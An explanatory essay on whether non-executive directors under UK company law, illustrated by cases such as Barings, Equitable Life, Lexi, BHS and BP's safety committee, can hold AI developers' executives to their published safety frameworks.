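# Can non-executive directors enforce safety commitments at AI developers? The UK board model and the frontier labs

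## Executive and non-executive directors in UK law, and what a safety commitment is

A company's board of directors is legally responsible for managing it. British companies normally have a unitary board, a single body on which executive and non-executive directors sit and vote together and share legal responsibility. Executive directors also hold management jobs in the company, such as chief executive or chief financial officer. Non-executive directors, usually called "outside directors" in the US, oversee the managers and have no management job themselves. Large German companies, by contrast, have separate boards for managers and overseers.

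Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models have published safety commitments, which are promises about how they will test, secure, delay or halt those models. A developer's safety framework is the document that sets out these commitments and the risk levels that trigger them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such a document. The developers write the frameworks themselves, and the executives who must carry them out are also responsible for revenue and for keeping pace with competitors. Non-executive directors have formal authority over those executives and are not responsible for shipping products themselves.

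Whether non-executive directors can hold executives to a safety commitment depends first on company law. Of the three developers whose boards have drawn most attention, only Google DeepMind is a UK company; OpenAI and Anthropic are American. The UK is still a good place to start because its regulators, courts and investors have spent more than thirty years working out what non-executives should do, and some of the failures during that time are publicly documented in detail.

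### One set of duties for both kinds of director

Every director, executive or not, owes the seven general duties in sections 171 to 177 of the Companies Act 2006. Many people in boardrooms assume that non-executives run a lower legal risk, an assumption that the law firm Irwin Mitchell calls "positively risky" in *NEDs Beware* (2026). The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the regulator that publishes the UK's governance code, points out in its *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024) that executive directors' duties extend to the whole business, not only the part each of them runs. The finance director of an AI developer therefore cannot treat model safety as a matter for the research team alone, and neither can a non-executive appointed for their knowledge of banking.

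Under section 171 a director must obey the company's constitution and use powers only for the purposes for which they were given. The constitution consists mainly of the articles of association, the company's internal rulebook. According to the government's *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*, it also includes decisions taken in accordance with the articles. If so, a formal board decision to adopt a safety framework might bind the directors, though the majority that adopted the framework could vote to change it.

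Section 172 matters most to a decision about releasing a model. A director must do what he or she believes, in good faith, will best promote the company's success for the benefit of all its members, who in practice are its shareholders. In doing so, the director must have regard to matters including the long-term consequences of the decision, the impact on the community and the environment, and the company's reputation for high standards of conduct. A non-executive who fears that a model is dangerous can base an argument on any of these, but the aim remains the shareholders' benefit, and each director decides how much weight to give each matter. The explanatory notes say that directors must do more than pay lip service to the list, but also that strategy and tactics are for directors to decide, not the courts, provided that they act in good faith. Two directors can therefore reach opposite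 conclusions about release from the same test results and both comply with section 172.

A company can change the aim of this duty. Under section 172(2), where a company has purposes other than the benefit of its members, its directors must work to achieve those purposes. Charities are the obvious example, but according to the explanatory notes, any company may adopt "unselfish" objectives that prevail over its members' interests. An AI developer could state in its articles that its purpose is to develop AI safely, and its directors would then owe the company a duty to pursue that purpose. They would still have considerable discretion, because directors decide in good faith what the purposes are and, in a company with mixed aims, how far the unselfish ones displace the shareholders' benefit. Shareholders can also rewrite most articles by special resolution, which takes at least 75% of the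 votes.

The nearest American equivalent is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic has this form. In *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company said that this form and the trust that elects some of its directors work together to align its governance with its mission. The duty to balance allows directors to put the public purpose first but does not require it in any given case. A LessWrong commenter on the announcement argued that the board of such a company could dismiss the chief executive at enormous cost to shareholders and still win in court, so long as it had weighed shareholders' interests by a reasonable process. A forum comment is not legal authority, but the argument is consistent with the balancing duty. Members of the public cannot sue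 over how directors struck the balance, because Delaware law allows only shareholders with a minimum stake to do so.

Section 173 requires directors to exercise independent judgement. The law firm EM Law (2024) explains that directors may not simply defer to a dominant colleague or promise an outsider how they will vote, even the shareholder who appointed them. This protects a non-executive who wants to resist pressure. It also limits what safety-minded directors can arrange among themselves, because they may not commit in advance to how they will decide. A group of non-executives who privately agreed never to approve a model above a certain risk threshold could be in breach. To be lawful, the restriction on directors' discretion would have to be in an agreement that the company enters into, or in its articles.

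Section 174 requires directors to exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence, judged by two tests that apply together. Under the objective test, a director must meet the standard of a reasonably diligent person with the knowledge, skill and experience that can be expected of someone carrying out the same functions in that company. Under the subjective test, the director must also use whatever knowledge, skill and experience he or she actually has. Suppose a retired diplomat and a professor of machine learning are both non-executives at an AI developer. Both must meet the standard of a competent non-executive of such a company, so the diplomat cannot plead ignorance of the business. The professor must also apply his or her technical expertise, and may be at fault for missing a warning in a test report that the diplomat could reasonably have missed.

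Because the objective test depends on a director's functions, the same duty can require different things of different people. The textbook *Gower's Principles of Modern Company Law*, quoted by the Centre for Enterprise, Markets and Ethics (CEME) in *Is the Non-Executive Director Worth Saving?*, concludes that the duty of care is uniform but that what a director must do to meet it varies between executives and non-executives, and between companies. Judges have had to decide case by case how much a non-executive may leave to colleagues. The remaining duties, in sections 175 to 177, concern conflicts of interest, benefits from third parties and personal interests in the company's transactions.

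### Where the difference lies

In practice, executives and non-executives have different contracts, different amounts of time and very different access to information. According to *Directors' duties*, by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, executives are usually employees with service contracts, while non-executives do not work for the company full time and generally stay out of its daily running. Non-executives have letters of appointment rather than service contracts. Under the FRC guidance, the letter should state the expected time commitment and warn that a takeover or a major difficulty may require more time.

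Getting information is the harder problem for non-executives, who learn about the business largely from board papers. These should be accurate, clear and early enough to read properly. Under the FRC guidance, the chief executive is responsible for ensuring that management supplies this information. A non-executive who wants to know whether a model failed a safety test therefore normally depends on the people whose wish to release it is in question. But non-executives can ask for more where the papers are inadequate, talk to staff at all levels, and take independent professional advice at the company's expense.

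The FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024*, which descends from a code the Cadbury Committee published in 1992, also sets a standard for listed companies. Under the Code, at least half the board, excluding the chair, should be independent non-executives. The chair should have been independent on appointment and should not also be chief executive. One of the independent directors should serve as senior independent director, a sounding board for the chair and an intermediary for other directors and shareholders whose concerns the chair or chief executive has not resolved. The audit and remuneration committees should consist entirely of independent non-executives, and the nomination committee should have a majority of them, so that executives do not check their own accounts, set their own pay or choose their own overseers.

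An independent director, in the general sense, is a non-executive with no tie to the company, its managers or its main owners that could sway judgement. The Code gives examples of ties that are likely to impair independence or appear to:

- employment by the company or its group within the last five years;
- a material business relationship with the company within the last three years;
- pay beyond a director's fee, including share options or performance-related pay;
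- close family ties with the company's advisers, directors or senior employees;
- cross-directorships or other significant links with fellow directors;
- acting as the representative of a significant shareholder;
- more than nine years on the board.

The board decides which directors to call independent, and it may give the label to someone who fails one of these tests if it explains why. The law does not require independent directors; the expectation comes from the Code alone (Sykes, Palmer and colleagues, 2025, *Corporate Governance 2025*).

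The Code covers companies with shares in two categories of the UK's official list, commercial companies and closed-ended investment funds, wherever they are incorporated. These companies must apply its broad principles. They must also follow each of its more detailed provisions, including those on board composition, or state publicly why they do not, an approach known as "comply or explain". The FRC describes the Code as good practice and "not a rulebook". It checks the quality of reporting in a random sample of 100 companies and leaves it to investors to challenge weak explanations. The Code does not cover private companies, though large ones must disclose their governance arrangements and can use the voluntary Wates Principles to do so. The Code therefore does not require a private UK company with a single foreign owner, such as Google DeepMind, to appoint any independent directors.

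### What a non-executive can do

Directors act collectively. Under the default rules in *The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008*, which private companies may adopt or replace, a board decides by majority vote at a meeting or by unanimous agreement outside one, and the chair has a casting vote in a tie. Even on a board that follows the Code, the independent directors may have a majority of only one. For example, on a board with an independent chair, four independent non-executives and four executives, the independent directors win by five to four if they vote together, but lose by the same margin if one of them sides with the executives.

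Which side has to win the vote also matters. The FRC recommends a formal schedule of matters that only the board can decide. If releasing a new model is on that schedule, the executives need a majority to go ahead. If the board has delegated release decisions to the chief executive, the objectors have to find out about a release in time and win a majority to stop it.

A non-executive acting alone can ask questions, object and vote against a proposal, but can do little else. Under the model articles any director can call a board meeting, so the executives cannot entirely keep a subject from the board. Under the Code the board should record in its minutes any concern that it cannot resolve, and a non-executive who resigns over one should send the chair a written statement for circulation to the board. The Code does not call for the statement to be published. Resignation can still damage the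 company if investors or journalists learn the reason, but it also removes the objecting director from the board.

A majority of the board can overrule the chief executive on a single release, withdraw the chief executive's authority to make such decisions, or end the appointment. The board delegates the chief executive's powers, and under the model articles directors may revoke any delegation in whole or in part. Where the Code applies, non-executives have "a prime role" in appointing and removing executive directors, and the chair should hold meetings with them without the executives present. Removing someone as a director does not end their employment contract, as the legal services firm LegalVision notes in *How Do I Appoint or Remove a Company Director in the UK?*, and a company that stops paying an executive director risks a claim for wrongful dismissal. The board can still dismiss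 a chief executive, but this risk makes it expensive.

Under section 168 of the Companies Act 2006, shareholders can remove any director before the end of a term by ordinary resolution, which takes a simple majority of the votes, whatever any agreement with the director says. They need no reason, but they must give 28 days' notice of the resolution and hold a meeting. The director may speak at the meeting and have written representations circulated beforehand. A company's articles cannot exclude the shareholders' right to remove directors, although the company can weaken it by issuing shares that carry extra votes on such a resolution, as a piece on the legal news site Mondaq explains. These shares protect a director who owns them, who is more often a founder than a non-executive. Under the Code, every director should face re-election each year. If a company has the model articles, its shareholders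 can also pass a special resolution instructing the board to take or refrain from a particular action.

Non-executives can therefore restrain executives on safety only as long as the holders of most of the votes tolerate it. When shares are widely spread, organising a majority takes time and publicity, and a director who has objected to a release can use both. A sole shareholder can replace the board after the notice period.

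### Why a safety commitment is not a director's duty

Google DeepMind's framework contains a clear example of a safety commitment. It defines "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could pose severe risks. In February 2025 Google DeepMind said that when a model reached one of these levels, staff would prepare safeguards and write a safety case, an assessable argument that they had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The "appropriate corporate governance body" would then review the safety case, and the company would release the model generally only if that body approved. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of some models, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025).

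This promise has a trigger, a required piece of evidence and a point at which somebody can refuse to proceed. The 2025 announcement does not require the board of directors to make that decision, so a committee of managers would satisfy its wording. Some of Anthropic's commitments do name the board. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, both the directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any decision to go ahead that rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk the company's model adds to what other developers' models already pose. A non-executive director has a right to vote on the matter if the commitment requires board approval, but may otherwise have to ask for a vote.

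Neither kind of promise is in itself a directors' duty. Under section 170 of the Act, directors owe their general duties to the company, so, according to the explanatory notes, "only the company can enforce them". A majority of the board usually decides whether to do so, even though the board's own conduct is in question. Shareholders can sometimes bring a derivative claim, a lawsuit on the company's behalf against its own directors, but they need the court's permission. A member of the public who relied on a published framework cannot sue the directors for breach of these duties.

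A shareholder who did reach court would still face the broad discretion that section 172 gives directors. In 2023 ClientEarth, an environmental charity that owned shares in the oil company Shell, tried to sue Shell's directors over their handling of climate risk. The High Court held that it was for the directors, acting in good faith, to decide how best to serve the company, and CEME reports that it declined to "superimpose" more specific obligations on their general duty of care. A court would probably respond the same way to a claim that directors had ignored a safety framework, unless the articles had made the framework a rule or a purpose of the company.

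Developers can also rewrite their safety commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, less than three years after version 1.0, and Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024. Revision is often sensible in a field that moves this fast, and some changes have tightened oversight. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic gave its trust the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports. But if a director objects that a release would break the framework, the executives may propose amending the framework first, and the law of directors' duties does not forbid this.

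A commitment can still affect what the duties require. Breaking a public promise may harm the company's reputation, which directors must consider under section 172. A director who never asked whether the company was following its safety framework would also struggle to show reasonable care. Some newer US and EU laws attach legal consequences to the frameworks themselves.

### Three ways to enforce a commitment

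"Enforce" can mean three things here. Non-executives may block a decision, for instance by voting down a release until the safety case is complete. They may dismiss or penalise the executives who broke the commitment. Under the Code, directors' pay arrangements should allow the company to withhold or recover sums and share awards, so a remuneration committee could penalise a breach financially without removing anyone. Or non-executives may bring in an outside authority, such as a regulator, a court or the shareholders in general meeting. Penningtons Manches Cooper notes that UK government bodies can investigate directors, and that a director whose misconduct is proved may face disqualification for up to 15 years. Only blocking stops a dangerous release before it happens. The other two work mainly by deterrence, which requires executives to believe that the board would act.

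Whether a board can do any of this depends on four things, against which each board below is assessed. Power is the legal ability to block a decision or dismiss an executive, which depends on whether the non-executives have enough votes and whether the decision reaches them at all. Information means learning of a breach early enough to act, preferably from someone other than the executives responsible. Independence means freedom from ties to owners or managers that would make a director reluctant to act. A large investor's nominee, for example, may have no ties to the chief executive and still want the product released. Protection from removal depends on who can end a director's appointment, how quickly and on what grounds, and how much influence the executives have over that decision.

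## UK court cases against directors who left matters to colleagues

Most English cases on how much a director may leave to colleagues arose after a company had lost money or collapsed. Much of the law comes from five judgments, the earliest reported in 1989 and the latest given in 2024. None concerns AI, and several of the directors were executives or took no part in the business. But the reasoning would apply to a non-executive whose colleagues broke a safety framework.

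### Blank cheques, a rogue trader and a board that trusted its actuaries

*Dorchester Finance v Stebbing* concerned a finance company with one active director, Mr Stebbing, and two non-executives with accounting backgrounds. The non-executives often signed blank cheques, which Stebbing later countersigned. Mr Justice Foster held that this was negligent and that all three directors were liable for the losses. He saw no difference in principle between the duties of executives and non-executives. The barrister Amit Gupta still puts this ruling first in *Non-Executive Directors*, a talk for people who take on the role. Foster also refused to excuse the three directors on the ground that they had acted honestly and reasonably. By signing blank cheques, the non-executives had given up their chance to check the payments. Directors who approved a model's release before seeing its test results would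 be doing much the same.

The defendants in *Barings* were managers, but judges have since applied the court's account of delegation to non-executives. Barings, then the UK's oldest investment bank, collapsed in February 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost about £827 million. The government asked the court to ban three of the bank's directors from running companies. According to the University of Zurich's case study *Directors' Duties*, they left Leeson in charge of both his trading and the back office, never had his unusually high profits assessed objectively, and did not challenge his growing requests for cash, which totalled £300 million. The court disqualified Andrew Tuckey, the deputy group chairman, for four years; Anthony Gamby for five; and Ronald Baker, Leeson's product manager, for six.

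In *In Re Barings Plc* (1998), Mr Justice Jonathan Parker held that directors have a continuing duty to know enough about the business to do their job. They may delegate tasks and trust the people below them "to a reasonable extent", but they must still supervise. How closely they must supervise depends on the facts, including each director's role. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision. Barings had let Nick Leeson both trade and control the settlement of his own trades. An AI developer would repeat that mistake if the team that trained a model also ran its safety tests and reported the results to the board, with nobody else checking.

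The case against the non-executives of Equitable Life, an insurer, was about trust in specialists. Until 1988 Equitable sold pension policies with a guaranteed annuity rate, the rate at which savings turn into a yearly income. When market rates fell below the guarantee in the 1990s, the board cut the bonuses of policyholders who used it, which made the guarantee worthless in practice. In 2000 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled that this broke Equitable's constitution. The ruling cost Equitable £1.5 billion. It sued its former directors, including nine non-executives, for £3.3 billion. *Liabilities of non-executive directors*, a note on the case by the law firm CMS, explains that the main complaint was that they had approved bonuses year after year without taking legal advice.

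The non-executives replied that they had relied on the society's actuaries, whose job was to advise on bonuses and who had dismissed the directors' concerns. They also said that nobody could have expected them to spot the problem in a single paragraph of long and complex board papers. In October 2003 Mr Justice Langley refused to throw the claim out before trial. A 1925 case had allowed directors to trust an official completely unless there were grounds for suspicion. Langley thought this out of date if it meant unquestioning reliance. He said that the law on how much questioning was enough was still developing and that the answer depended on the facts. He stressed that he was not calling the society's case "even probably right".

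No court decided whether these directors had asked enough questions, because Equitable dropped the case in December 2005. RTÉ's *Equitable gives up on legal action* reports that the society contributed £10 million towards the costs of the last nine former directors it was pursuing, which took its legal bill to £45 million. *Equitable Life v Bowley* therefore shows only that non-executives who trusted specialists may have to defend that trust at trial.

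### Lexi and BHS: would speaking up have changed anything?

A director who did nothing can argue that acting would have made no difference. In *Lexi Holdings v Luqman*, the managing director, Shaid Luqman, took almost £60 million from the company through fictitious loans, false documents and misuse of its bank accounts. Two of his sisters were directors, and both knew that he had convictions for dishonesty. In an early ruling, *Lexi Holdings Plc v Luqman*, by Henderson, Evans-Lombe and Briggs (2008), the judge described them as acting as their brothers' "puppets". The claim against the sisters failed at trial because the company could not show that their inaction had caused the loss, according to *UK* (2008), a Corporate Law and Governance blog post from the day of the judgment. The judge thought that Luqman would have tricked them, as he had other directors.

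The Court of Appeal reversed this in 2009. According to CMS's *Directors' fiduciary duties*, the appeal judges reasoned that if the sisters had asked proper questions, they would have discovered the fraud and told the auditors and the other directors. The auditors could not then have approved the accounts without qualification, and the company would not have obtained its larger bank loans. Gupta puts the judgments against the sisters at £37 million and £41 million. Crowell & Moring's *It Wasn't Me!* (2009) says courts had previously been reluctant to hold directors liable for colleagues' wrongdoing because it was difficult to prove that an omission had caused a loss. Lexi's auditors and banks could each withhold something the company needed. A non-executive who discovers that an AI model is unsafe may have no such outsider to turn to, unless a law or a contract provides one.

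The largest awards followed the collapse of the department store chain BHS. Retail Acquisitions, a company majority-owned by Dominic Chappell, bought the group in March 2015, and Chappell became a director of BHS together with Lennart Henningson and Dominic Chandler. BHS went into administration in April 2016 with debts of more than £1 billion, and about 11,000 jobs were lost. The liquidators sued the directors, and Mr Justice Leech gave the main judgment in June 2024 (*Anthony John Wright and Geoffrey Paul Rowley v Dominic Joseph Andrew Chappell*).

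One claim was for wrongful trading, which means continuing to trade after a director knows or should know that insolvency is inevitable. The liquidators proposed six dates by which the directors knew or should have known this. Leech accepted only the last, 8 September 2015, and ordered Henningson and Chandler to contribute £6.5 million each. He also held that the directors had breached their duties in June 2015, when insolvency was probable, by taking on new borrowing without considering the creditors' interests. In August 2024 he set the compensation for continuing to trade after that breach at £110.23 million, according to a law firm's alert on JD Supra, and the liquidators may recover all of it from either Chappell or Henningson. Leech notes that Chandler had settled before that hearing.

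These sums do not reflect passivity alone, since Leech found that one purpose of the June borrowing was to secure Henningson a secret commission of £300,000. His finding on merely probable insolvency is also open to challenge. Alexander, Stonefrost and Willson, in *Magnum Opus on Wrongful Trading and Misfeasance*, point out that some lawyers may think directors in that position should be liable only for wrongful trading, as Parliament provided, and other High Court judges are free not to follow Leech.

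BHS had taken advice from leading lawyers and accountants, none of whom had told the board that insolvency was inevitable. Leech gave that fact little weight, because it was for the directors to judge the company's prospects. By the same reasoning, the directors of an AI developer could rely on an outside laboratory's measurements of what a model can do, but could not assume that the laboratory approved of the release because it had raised no objection.

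Five of the liquidators' eight claims about particular transactions failed because the liquidators could not prove that the directors' breaches had caused the loss. Wilberforce Chambers' *Judgment handed down in Re BHS Group Ltd* (2024), by the barristers who acted for Henningson, explains that if he had protested, Chappell would have had him removed and gone ahead. A director whom a dominant owner can easily remove may therefore escape liability for keeping quiet, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest on boards where directors are most likely to lose their jobs for objecting.

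### What a director has to ask

A director's duty of care depends on their functions, which judges infer from what the director actually did as well as from the job title. A non-executive may rely on executives who appear competent and honest until something should have raised suspicion. The director must then investigate or tell someone who can.

Gupta quotes the judge in *Continental Assurance* (2001), who said that a non-executive's duty to monitor executives does not extend to overruling specialists such as the finance director: "The duty is not to ensure that the company gets everything right." If a chief scientist carefully explains why a model is safe, a non-executive with a career in banking may normally accept the explanation.

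But a general assurance may not be enough. Gupta also describes a 2017 case about a company that checked whether meat was halal. One director had asked the accountants whether the company was meeting its financial obligations, and they assured him it was. The judge found him honest and bright but still held him liable over unpaid VAT, partly because he had never asked whether VAT was due. A non-executive who asks whether the company is "following the framework" might likewise need to ask whether staff have finished each test the framework requires.

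A non-executive director who receives a direct allegation needs to do more than ask a question about it. CMS's *Delegation or abdication?* (2005) describes a senior non-executive at Finelist, a listed company, who chaired its audit and remuneration committees. He failed to deal properly with serious allegations about financial irregularities and the finance director's conduct, and the court disqualified him for three years. A non-executive at an AI developer would be in a similar position if an employee warned the board that managers had concealed a failed safety test.

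Being on the board mainly for one's reputation is no defence either. In *Selby*, a 2021 case, a non-executive chair's job was to use his contacts and good name to attract investors. The court disqualified him for four years for ignoring signs of a fraud in which he took no part, Irwin Mitchell reports. The executives received bans of 11 to 14 years, according to Mills & Reeve's *Disqualification of non-executive director* (2022). But in another case, partly because of difficulties over timing, the government failed to prove its case against a non-executive with a limited role in a company that had misled buyers of land, according to Wedlake Bell's *Secretary of State for Business Energy and Industrial Strategy v Lord*.

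The courts are much more tolerant of bad decisions than of inattention. In *Sharp v Blank* (2019), shareholders sued the directors of Lloyds over its takeover of the bank HBOS. The judge examined the board papers and the non-executives' questions in detail and found the directors not liable. Alexander and colleagues explain that to win such a claim, a claimant must show that no reasonable director would have made the decision. A board that properly discusses its safety framework and then knowingly sets it aside may therefore be in a stronger legal position than one that never notices the framework has been breached.

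### Who can bring a claim

While a company is solvent, its board normally decides whether to sue a director for breach of duty, and boards rarely sue their own members. After a collapse, a liquidator decides, and has a strong incentive to pursue anyone with money or insurance.

Under Part 11 of the Companies Act 2006, a shareholder needs a judge's permission to continue a derivative claim. The judge must refuse if a director seeking to promote the company's success would not pursue the claim, or if the company has authorised or ratified the conduct. Otherwise the judge weighs factors that include the shareholder's good faith and the importance of the claim to the company. Any damages go to the company, so a shareholder who sues takes on the work and risk of a claim that benefits all shareholders.

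Shareholders can ratify a director's breach of duty by ordinary resolution, although the directors concerned cannot vote their own shares. A sole shareholder who wanted a model released could therefore forgive the directors who allowed its release. Shareholders lose this power once the company is so close to insolvency that directors must put creditors' interests first, as Alexander and colleagues note.

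The Act also allows a derivative claim over a breach that has not yet happened, so in theory a shareholder could ask a court to stop a release. But the shareholder would have to hear about the release in time, get the court's permission and overcome the wide discretion that courts allow directors, which defeated ClientEarth's case against Shell. In practice, these claims come after a financial loss.

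Disqualification does not depend on proof of loss. According to the law firm Wansbroughs, the High Court confirmed in a 2026 case about the failed finance group Greensill that a director can face disqualification proceedings even if the alleged misconduct did not cause the insolvency. The case was brought under section 6 of the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986, which covers directors of companies that have become insolvent or been dissolved. Section 8 lets the government seek a ban in the public interest even when the company is solvent, and the court must consider potential as well as actual harm. All of these remedies apply to what directors have already done, and none gives a non-executive an extra vote, a veto or earlier access to the test results.

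### A release in breach of the framework

Suppose a UK developer's framework forbids releasing any model with advanced hacking abilities until the board approves a safety case. The chief executive releases such a model without asking the board. The last board papers had mentioned that testing was behind schedule, and none of the non-executives had asked about it.

In the first version of the story, the model sells well and harms nobody. The chief executive may still have breached section 171, because Leech accepted in the BHS case that a director who enters into a transaction knowing that the board has not authorised it breaches their duty, unless the company ratifies it. The non-executives may also have been careless, since the delay should have prompted them to ask a question. But the company has no loss to recover, and a judge would probably refuse a shareholder permission to sue because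 no sensible director would spend the company's money on the case. The government could apply for a ban, but would have to show that the non-executives were unfit to be directors. Failing to ask one question about a voluntary promise is far less serious than the incompetence at Barings. The board could still dismiss the chief executive, since that power does not depend on any of these cases.

In the second version, criminals use the model to break into customers' systems, and the developer pays out £500 million. The testing delay now looks like a missed warning, and a professor of machine learning on the board would find it harder than a banker would to explain not asking about it. But the claimant must also prove that asking would have prevented the loss, by showing that the missing safety case would have revealed the danger, that the board would have stopped or delayed the release, and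 that this would have prevented the attacks.

Whether non-executives would be liable for failing to stop a release could depend on who controls the company. If they had the votes to stop it, their position would resemble that of the Lexi sisters, whose questions, had they asked them, would have led to the end of the fraud. If a single owner wanted the release and could replace the non-executives, they could use Henningson's argument that protest would have been futile. A judge could also excuse directors who had acted honestly and reasonably. In either case, harm to customers would count only as far as the company had to pay for it.

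### Does the fear of being sued make directors ask earlier?

A non-executive who knows about Lexi or Finelist may worry about personal liability, and so has a reason to ask about late safety tests while the board can still delay a release. Executives who expect the question have a reason to finish the tests. According to Saunders' *A Guide to Directors' Duties 2026*, minutes help directors defend themselves if they show debate and questions, but not if they record only approval. The guide also reports that more than 1,000 directors received bans in 2024–25, a figure that covers directors of every kind.

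For a non-executive of a solvent company, however, the risk of paying damages is small. CMS described claims against non-executives as rare even when it reported the Equitable Life ruling. Insurance can cover legal costs and compensation. Policies exclude fraud and dishonesty, but a non-executive who failed to ask a question is not usually accused of either. Many claims are also settled. Keith Smith, Chappell's uncle and a fellow BHS director, settled for £3.5 million, a small fraction of what the court later awarded against Henningson. The academic article *Equitable life and director liability* calls the damages claimed from Equitable Life's directors unrealistic, but records a widespread feeling that some of them "got off lightly".

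BHS is the main evidence against this relaxed view. The directors owed more than the £20 million limit on their insurance, but Leech refused to reduce their liability to match it. He agreed that a reduction would send the wrong message to directors who took risks without buying enough cover. A ruinous award is therefore possible, even if few non-executives will ever face one.

Fear of liability can also change directors' behaviour without improving safety. After the Equitable Life ruling in 2003, City lawyers told the Law Gazette that the risk would deter people from becoming non-executives. Those who do serve may ask questions mainly to protect themselves. For example, a director can ask about a late safety test, have a plausible answer recorded in the minutes and vote for the release, and will have a good defence if the model causes harm.

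## BP's safety committee of non-executives, 2005 to 2010

A company can give a few non-executives the specific job of asking about safety. BP, the London-listed oil company, had such a committee when an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in March 2005, and still had it when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 in April 2010. The committee is a close precedent for a safety committee at an AI developer, and it is well documented because US investigators later published much of what BP's managers had told it.

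### The committee's job and its sources

Only non-executives sat on the committee, which oversaw all of BP's non-financial risks, from accidents to unethical conduct. The fullest account of its work before 2006 comes from the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chair, former US secretary of state James Baker. The committee reviewed management's yearly report on health, safety and the environment, compared BP's non-financial performance with its annual plan, and endorsed the sustainability report that BP sent to shareholders. By early 2007 it had added "safety" to its name, becoming the Safety, Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee.

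The committee monitored managers but did not approve their decisions. The board delegated the running of BP to the chief executive, John Browne, within written limits. He had to consider how an action's health, safety and environmental consequences would affect long-term shareholder value, and he could not allow unsafe conditions for people working for BP. Neither limit set a level of risk at which a refinery had to shut down, whereas an AI developer's safety framework can set one for a model.

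BP had no controlling owner, and its shareholders voted on every director each year, so the chief executive could not simply remove a non-executive who asked awkward questions. The committee was weak because its information came through several layers of management. Each refinery manager wrote an annual safety report. The refining business combined these reports and dropped the separate figures for each refinery. The division above it then added reports from its other businesses, and head office staff wrote a summary for the committee.

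Between 2002 and 2004, leaks increased at BP's Toledo refinery, overdue inspections increased at Whiting, and reports from Texas City indicated that the plant was deteriorating. The Baker Panel concluded that BP's top executives either did not receive this information or did not appreciate its significance. Managers told the committee that safety performance, measured by injury frequency, had improved by 16% in 2003 and 6% in 2004.

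The committee did receive warnings. Managers reported three serious incidents at the Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, and a major shutdown at Texas City in 2001 linked to the condition of the plant. In the report for 2002 they promised that head office would monitor overdue inspections and leaks, but later reports did not discuss the results. In the report for 2004 they admitted "no material improvement" in a widespread tolerance of breaches of basic safety rules. Directors who compared each year's report with the last could have asked for the missing results. It is unclear whether any did, because the Baker Panel had no direct contact with the board and saw only parts of the committee's minutes.

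### Texas City and the Baker Panel

BP formed and funded the Baker Panel after an urgent recommendation from the US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The panel's eleven members examined safety at all five of BP's US refineries. Their charter barred them from assigning blame for Texas City. They and their staff interviewed more than 700 people.

The panel's main criticism was that BP relied mainly on injury rates to judge process safety as well as personal safety. Personal safety means preventing accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle crashes, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing the leaks, fires and explosions that can kill many people at once. A refinery with very few slips can still have badly corroded pipes, and the panel found that BP's improving injury rates had given it "a false sense of confidence".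 Even in the report for 2005, managers told the committee that performance, excluding Texas City, was in line with BP's historical improvement.

The panel also found that the board had not ensured that management put an effective process safety system in place. It judged the board against best practice, and said it did not believe the directors had failed in any legal duty.

The panel made ten recommendations. One was that BP adopt a set of process safety indicators within six months and that the board monitor them. The set would include lagging indicators, which count past accidents, and leading indicators, such as overdue inspections, which can show that safeguards are weakening before an accident. As a stopgap, the panel suggested an index that counts fires, explosions, hazardous releases and the injuries they cause, with each death counting ten times. BP would divide the total by the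 hours worked and multiply by 200,000, roughly the hours that 100 employees work in a year. In the panel's example, a plant with 400 employees and a count of 32 scores 8. The index would count a fire on a scaffold board in a process unit but not a worker breaking a leg on ice.

The panel also wanted an independent monitor to report to the board every year for at least five years. BP said it would adopt the recommendations, according to Convenience Store News' *Panel Finds Dangerous Conditions*. Browne had announced the week before that he would leave 17 months earlier than planned. In February 2007 BP's chairman, Peter Sutherland, told shareholders that the board's safety committee had "played a particularly important role during the year", according to Occupational Health & Safety's *BP Chairman Vows Improvement, Backs Safety Committee* (2007). The panel had criticised the board's oversight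 a month earlier.

### An independent expert, but for refineries

In 2007 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that BP appoint another non-executive director, with expertise in refinery operations and process safety, and put that person on the safety committee. BP had not done so by the Deepwater Horizon disaster, according to the board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016).

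BP instead hired Duane Wilson, a retired ConocoPhillips refining executive who had sat on the Baker Panel, to advise the board on process safety for five years. It expanded the committee's role and set up a group of senior managers to oversee operational risk. It also created the "Orange Book", a set of leading and lagging indicators that the committee received every quarter.

These changes gave the committee more frequent figures and an adviser from outside BP's management. But Wilson was not a director and had no vote. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board criticised the limited information in the Orange Book and argued that directors without relevant experience might depend entirely on a BP employee to tell them what it left out. An AI developer would have the same problem if its safety committee had an expert adviser but no member who could read a test report critically.

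The monitoring the Baker Panel recommended also covered only the five US refineries, because those were all BP had asked the panel to examine. Drilling belonged to a different division, Exploration and Production. The committee's remit covered the whole company, so its members could ask for the same monitoring of drilling, but none had a professional background in offshore drilling.

### Deepwater Horizon

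On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the contractor Transocean, exploded. The accident caused the largest offshore oil spill in US history.

BP developed a stronger system for managing risk after Texas City, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the company had not applied it effectively at Macondo. BP was still introducing the system site by site, and 47 of its 54 Exploration and Production sites had adopted it by the end of 2009. A former BP vice-president for drilling described "incredible pressure" to cut costs in 2008 and 2009. The vice-president in charge at the time of the accident had cost targets in his performance contract but no goals for process safety.

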